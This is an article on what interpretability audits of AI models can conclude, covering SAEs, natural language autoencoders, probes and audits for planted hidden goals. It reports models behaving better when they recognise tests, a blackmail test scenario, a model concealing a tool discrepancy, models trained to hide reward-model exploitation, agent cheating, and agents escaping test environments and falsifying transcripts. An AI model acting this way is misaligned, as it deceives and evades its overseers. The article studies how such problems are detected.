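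Suppose a model writes shorter sentences when it is uncertain about the facts. It might have a unit that tracks uncertainty and makes a full stop more likely. But the habit could also result from thousands of weights that each make "and", "which" or "because" slightly less likely in unfamiliar contexts. The description of the model's behaviour would then still be true, even though no neuron, feature or piece of a weight matrix had that role. Ablating any one of the weights would change almost nothing, and a complete list of them would be faithful but no easier to read than the network.

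## What an audit can conclude from describable units

Auditors of an AI model investigate whether it has dangerous habits or hidden goals. They rarely need to describe the whole network, and their findings range from "look into this" to "nothing dangerous is present". How faithful their units must be to the model's computation depends on what they want to claim.

| Claim | What it requires | How to test it |
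|---|---|---|
| Here is a lead to check | The units point to real problems often enough to be worth the time | Check the lead by other means |
| This concept is represented | The activations differ when the concept is present | Add or remove the concept and see whether the measurement changes |
| This concept drives the behaviour | Changing the concept changes the output | Intervene on the original model |
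| The model reasons in these steps | The explanation is mechanistically faithful | Intervene on each step and compare the effects with predictions |
| Nothing dangerous is present | The units cover every dangerous concept and mechanism | Find out how often the same audit misses a known problem |

### Leads

Even a very unreliable tool can supply useful leads for an audit. Suppose only one lead in five is right and each takes an hour to check. The auditor then finds a real problem every five hours on average. The false leads waste time, but checking keeps them out of the report.

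Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have helped auditors in this way, even though their descriptions contain many false claims. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts. In each one, the NLA's explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the answer began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

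Researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and they later found such examples. This finding doesn't depend on the accuracy of the NLA's text, because anyone can read the faulty examples. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they caused the problem.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

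Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

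Nobody can check such a statement against the model's actual beliefs, so the researchers changed how much each situation resembled a test and looked at whether their measurement changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any token's explanation referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1% of real conversations.

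Steering the model towards its representation of being tested raised the figure, and steering it away lowered the figure, in all six evaluations where the researchers tried both. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the figure or left it unchanged in eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough that they could be noise.

This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents something related to being tested, but the percentages are hard to interpret. If each explanation had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, the 50 explanations together would flag 26% of transcripts:

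$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{50} \approx 0.26$$

With 100 tokens per transcript, the figure would be 45%. The method can also miss awareness that is explicit in the model's output. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number containing explicit suspicion, apparently because the sample rarely included the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

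A model could also represent that a prompt looks like a test without this affecting its behavior. Barez and colleagues urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its published account of how it tested the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings from inside the model connect its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

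In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap, because linking awareness to a choice is an interpretation of a single run. To show that awareness drives the behaviour, researchers need to know what the model would have done without it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares how often models cheat with and without a sentence in the prompt saying that the environment is part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one environment and a very obvious cue. An interpretability researcher could run a corresponding test by suppressing the model's representation of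 being tested and counting how often it cheats.

### A wrong answer from a tool

The audit of Opus 4.6 also produced a claim about the steps in the model's reasoning. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that answer. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

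An attribution graph used to check this showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote the answer, it attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own.

The agreement makes it likely that the model calculated the answer early. But the graph only estimates causal effects from gradients. A stronger test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and check whether the model then reports 492. The conclusion that the model had not planned to deceive is less secure, because it depends on the NLA not mentioning deception at earlier tokens, and NLA explanations can be incomplete as well as wrong.

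### What a reconstruction score can hide

An auditor who claims that nothing dangerous is present needs to know what the units leave out. FVE can't provide this. Suppose an activation has 1,000 independent directions, each with a variance of 1. In one direction, the value is +1 when a request is harmful and −1 when it is harmless, and the two are equally common. A dictionary reconstructs the other 999 directions perfectly and always gives 0 for this one:

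$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{1}{1000} = 0.999$$

A probe on the original activation could identify every harmful request from the sign of that one number, but on the reconstruction it could do no better than chance.

Rare concepts are even easier to lose. Suppose the value in that direction is 10 on 1 token in 100,000 and 0 everywhere else. Its variance is about $10^2/100{,}000 = 0.001$, so dropping the direction lowers FVE by only about one millionth, even though a probe could still detect the concept perfectly.

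Measuring the average loss wouldn't expose the problem either. If dropping the concept raises the model's loss by 5 nats whenever the concept occurs, the average rises by only 0.00005 nats, far less than any of Delisle and Tan's SAEs added. A random test set of 10,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no example of the concept. An auditor would need about 300,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

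Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) found something similar in a real model. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, they ran Llama-3-8B on SAE reconstructions and removed every feature that had been active fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million tokens. About 89% of the test passages would normally have used at least one of the removed features, but the average loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. Average loss can therefore barely change even when thousands of rare features are missing. The result doesn't show that any of these features mattered for safety, because the researchers didn't examine what they represented.

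Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't rule out danger. The information would be in the code, but it could be spread over several features with harmless-sounding labels.

### Harmful intent and plain probes

When auditors already know which concept they are looking for, they may not need describable units. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the original activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 SAE features could, but it did clearly worse than the activation probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

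A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on those prompts than one on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information, much like the dictionary with the missing direction. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap.

The SAE features did have one advantage. Each probe used only a few of them, so the researchers could see that it was relying on accidental patterns in their data, which they then corrected. After this and related work, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

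Plain probes don't solve the coverage problem either. Auditors need labelled examples of a concept to train a probe for it, so they can't use probes to discover a danger that nobody has thought of.

### An audit of a model with a hidden goal

Researchers can measure coverage more directly by planting a problem and seeing whether auditors find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a fictional study of reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

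The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it discovered that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the task. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. The researchers had trained the SAEs on generic text that didn't include the fictional study. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the study. The researchers also trained the NLA on generic text, but it began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could draw on what that model had learned. Its explanations sometimes mentioned the fictional study.

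The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but never mentioned reward models. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. When the auditor could search only the pretraining documents, searching alone worked well and adding NLAs didn't help.

An audit that misses the problem at least 85% of the time provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal like this one, and the audit finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The probability that a model has such a goal after a clean audit is

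$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 0.086$$

The audit reduced the probability that the model has the goal from 10% to 8.6%. Twenty independent audits would find the goal 96% of the time, but repeated audits with the same tools aren't independent. If an NLA reads a layer where the concept doesn't appear, running it again on that layer won't find the concept.

### AuditBench

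Auditors' success with a single planted goal is weak evidence of how well they would do on others. *AuditBench* (2026) therefore provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models were also trained not to confess. An investigator agent tries to identify each behaviour using different sets of tools.

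Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent reach the right answer. An agent may not know when to use a tool, or may be unable to separate the tool's useful results from noise. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only examined the model's outputs. The most effective of these used another language model to generate a wide variety of prompts.

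Audits also succeeded more often when the researchers had implanted the behaviour through synthetic documents than when they had used demonstrations. The misaligned Haiku model learned about reward models from synthetic documents, so its audit success rates may be higher than auditors should expect elsewhere. A developer who reports a clean audit should therefore test the same procedure on several kinds of planted problem.

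### What a certificate for an SAE guarantees

A success rate on planted problems is an estimate from examples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer a mathematical guarantee of something much narrower. Their certificate gives an upper limit on the original model's average loss, calculated through its SAE. If the limit is low enough, they conclude that the SAE preserves a useful amount of the model's predictive behaviour.

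They first record which features are among the 64 most active on any token of a large sample of text. They then run the model on SAE reconstructions that use only those features, and measure its loss on separate passages of 32 tokens. With 95% confidence,

$$\text{original model's loss} \le \hat{R} + \hat{\varepsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling margin}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the loss with the SAE in place, and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the average size of the change in loss that the SAE causes. $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of passages that need a feature missing from the first sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. Because $\hat{\varepsilon}$ ignores the sign of each change, a decrease in loss on one passage can't cancel an increase on another, as it can in the usual "loss recovered" score.

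For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, $\hat{R}$ is 6.21 bits, $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is 0.92 and $\Delta\hat{\eta}$ is about 0.05. With 10,000 test passages, the sampling margin adds 0.75, so the upper limit on the model's loss is 7.92 bits. The model's measured loss is 5.29 bits, and testing the model directly would give a tighter limit of about 5.50. An auditor would go through the SAE to find out how much of the model's behaviour the SAE preserves.

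An SAE passes if the limit is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal apply this standard to a stricter version of the certificate, which adds a penalty for the number of possible sets of features. Their main SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed. They also tested SAEs at eight layers of Llama. Those at layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 passed, while those at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 failed, and no amount of test data would have made them pass.

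The standard is low, since the SAE at layer 20 passed even though the model's most likely next token with the SAE in place matched the original's only 36% of the time. At layer 30, the figure was 67%. These SAEs might do better under normal conditions, because they ran with at most 64 active features in this test but were originally trained with 192.

The guarantee applies only to text like the test passages. The certificates still passed with 15% of the tokens replaced at random, but failed on completely random tokens. An auditor therefore can't use a certificate for ordinary web text to rule out that the model reacts to an unusual trigger phrase.

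A certificate also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since swapping the labels of any two features would leave every term unchanged. It doesn't guarantee that the features cover every concept either. A concept that occurs on 1 token in 100,000 appears in about 1 passage in 3,000, so even if leaving it out changed the loss on those passages by the maximum of 17 bits, the average would change by only about 0.005 bits.

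### How Anthropic argues that its models are safe

Anthropic's recent documents use readable units as one source of evidence among several. *White-Box Interpretability* describes how Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos Preview with SAE features that had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to identify which features mattered to the model's behaviour.

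Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies mainly on behavioural evidence. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated audit investigations per model, monitored internal use and reviewed training data. The analyses of model internals appear under "Reliability of this alignment assessment". This placement suggests that Anthropic treats them as a check on the behavioural tests.

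Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to claiming that nothing dangerous is present. It calls unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive "very unlikely". It bases this on four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training processes, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The overall conclusion is stronger than any one argument supports, so it depends on the arguments being at least partly independent.

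Evaluation awareness could undermine that independence. If several generations of models behaved well because they recognised the tests, the experience with earlier models and the current assessment would both be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think the field should worry less about faithfulness and judge its tools by what they help people do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this pragmatic approach in December 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

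Henry gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Henry found no mention of interpretability in either the investigators' report or OpenAI's. A tool that revealed even one falsified transcript would have been valuable, even if it did not faithfully describe the model's computation.

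The pragmatic view is right that a tool can give auditors useful leads without faithfully describing a model's computation. An NLA helped researchers find faulty training data even though its text was often false, and DeepMind's linear probes detected harmful requests without explaining how the model processed them.

Researchers can measure a tool's usefulness only where they know the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a highlighting system that is useful because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. If that stopped being true in a new situation, users would keep trusting the highlights. A tool that finds planted goals might also fail on goals that arise in other ways, and researchers couldn't tell this from its record on the planted ones. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

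An auditor who wants to rely on a tool in cases where nobody can check the answer needs some reason to think it will work there, such as evidence that it tracks the model's own computation.

### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit can judge its claims only if the report gives them the following information:

- **The fidelity measure.** The report should name the measure, the layer and the text. FVE should come with a second figure that excludes any dominant direction, and "loss recovered" with the extra loss in nats.
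- **The unexplained remainder.** For any concept that matters, auditors can fit one probe to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then report the difference. They should also say which layers and tokens they did not examine. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.
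- **Tests on new inputs.** These should include cases where rival explanations predict different behaviour, and planted problems that show how often the audit fails.
- **Interventions on the original model.** A change to a replacement model tests only the replacement. The report should give the size of each effect and compare it with a control, such as steering in a random direction.
- **Agreement between unlike methods.** If two methods are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 9% of the time. If they always fail together, the second adds nothing.

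An NLA and an SAE that read the same layer may miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a method that doesn't use activations. In the language-switching case, the researchers compared the NLA's explanations with the model's answer to an altered prompt and with the model's training data. An error in the NLA would not have affected the answer or the data.
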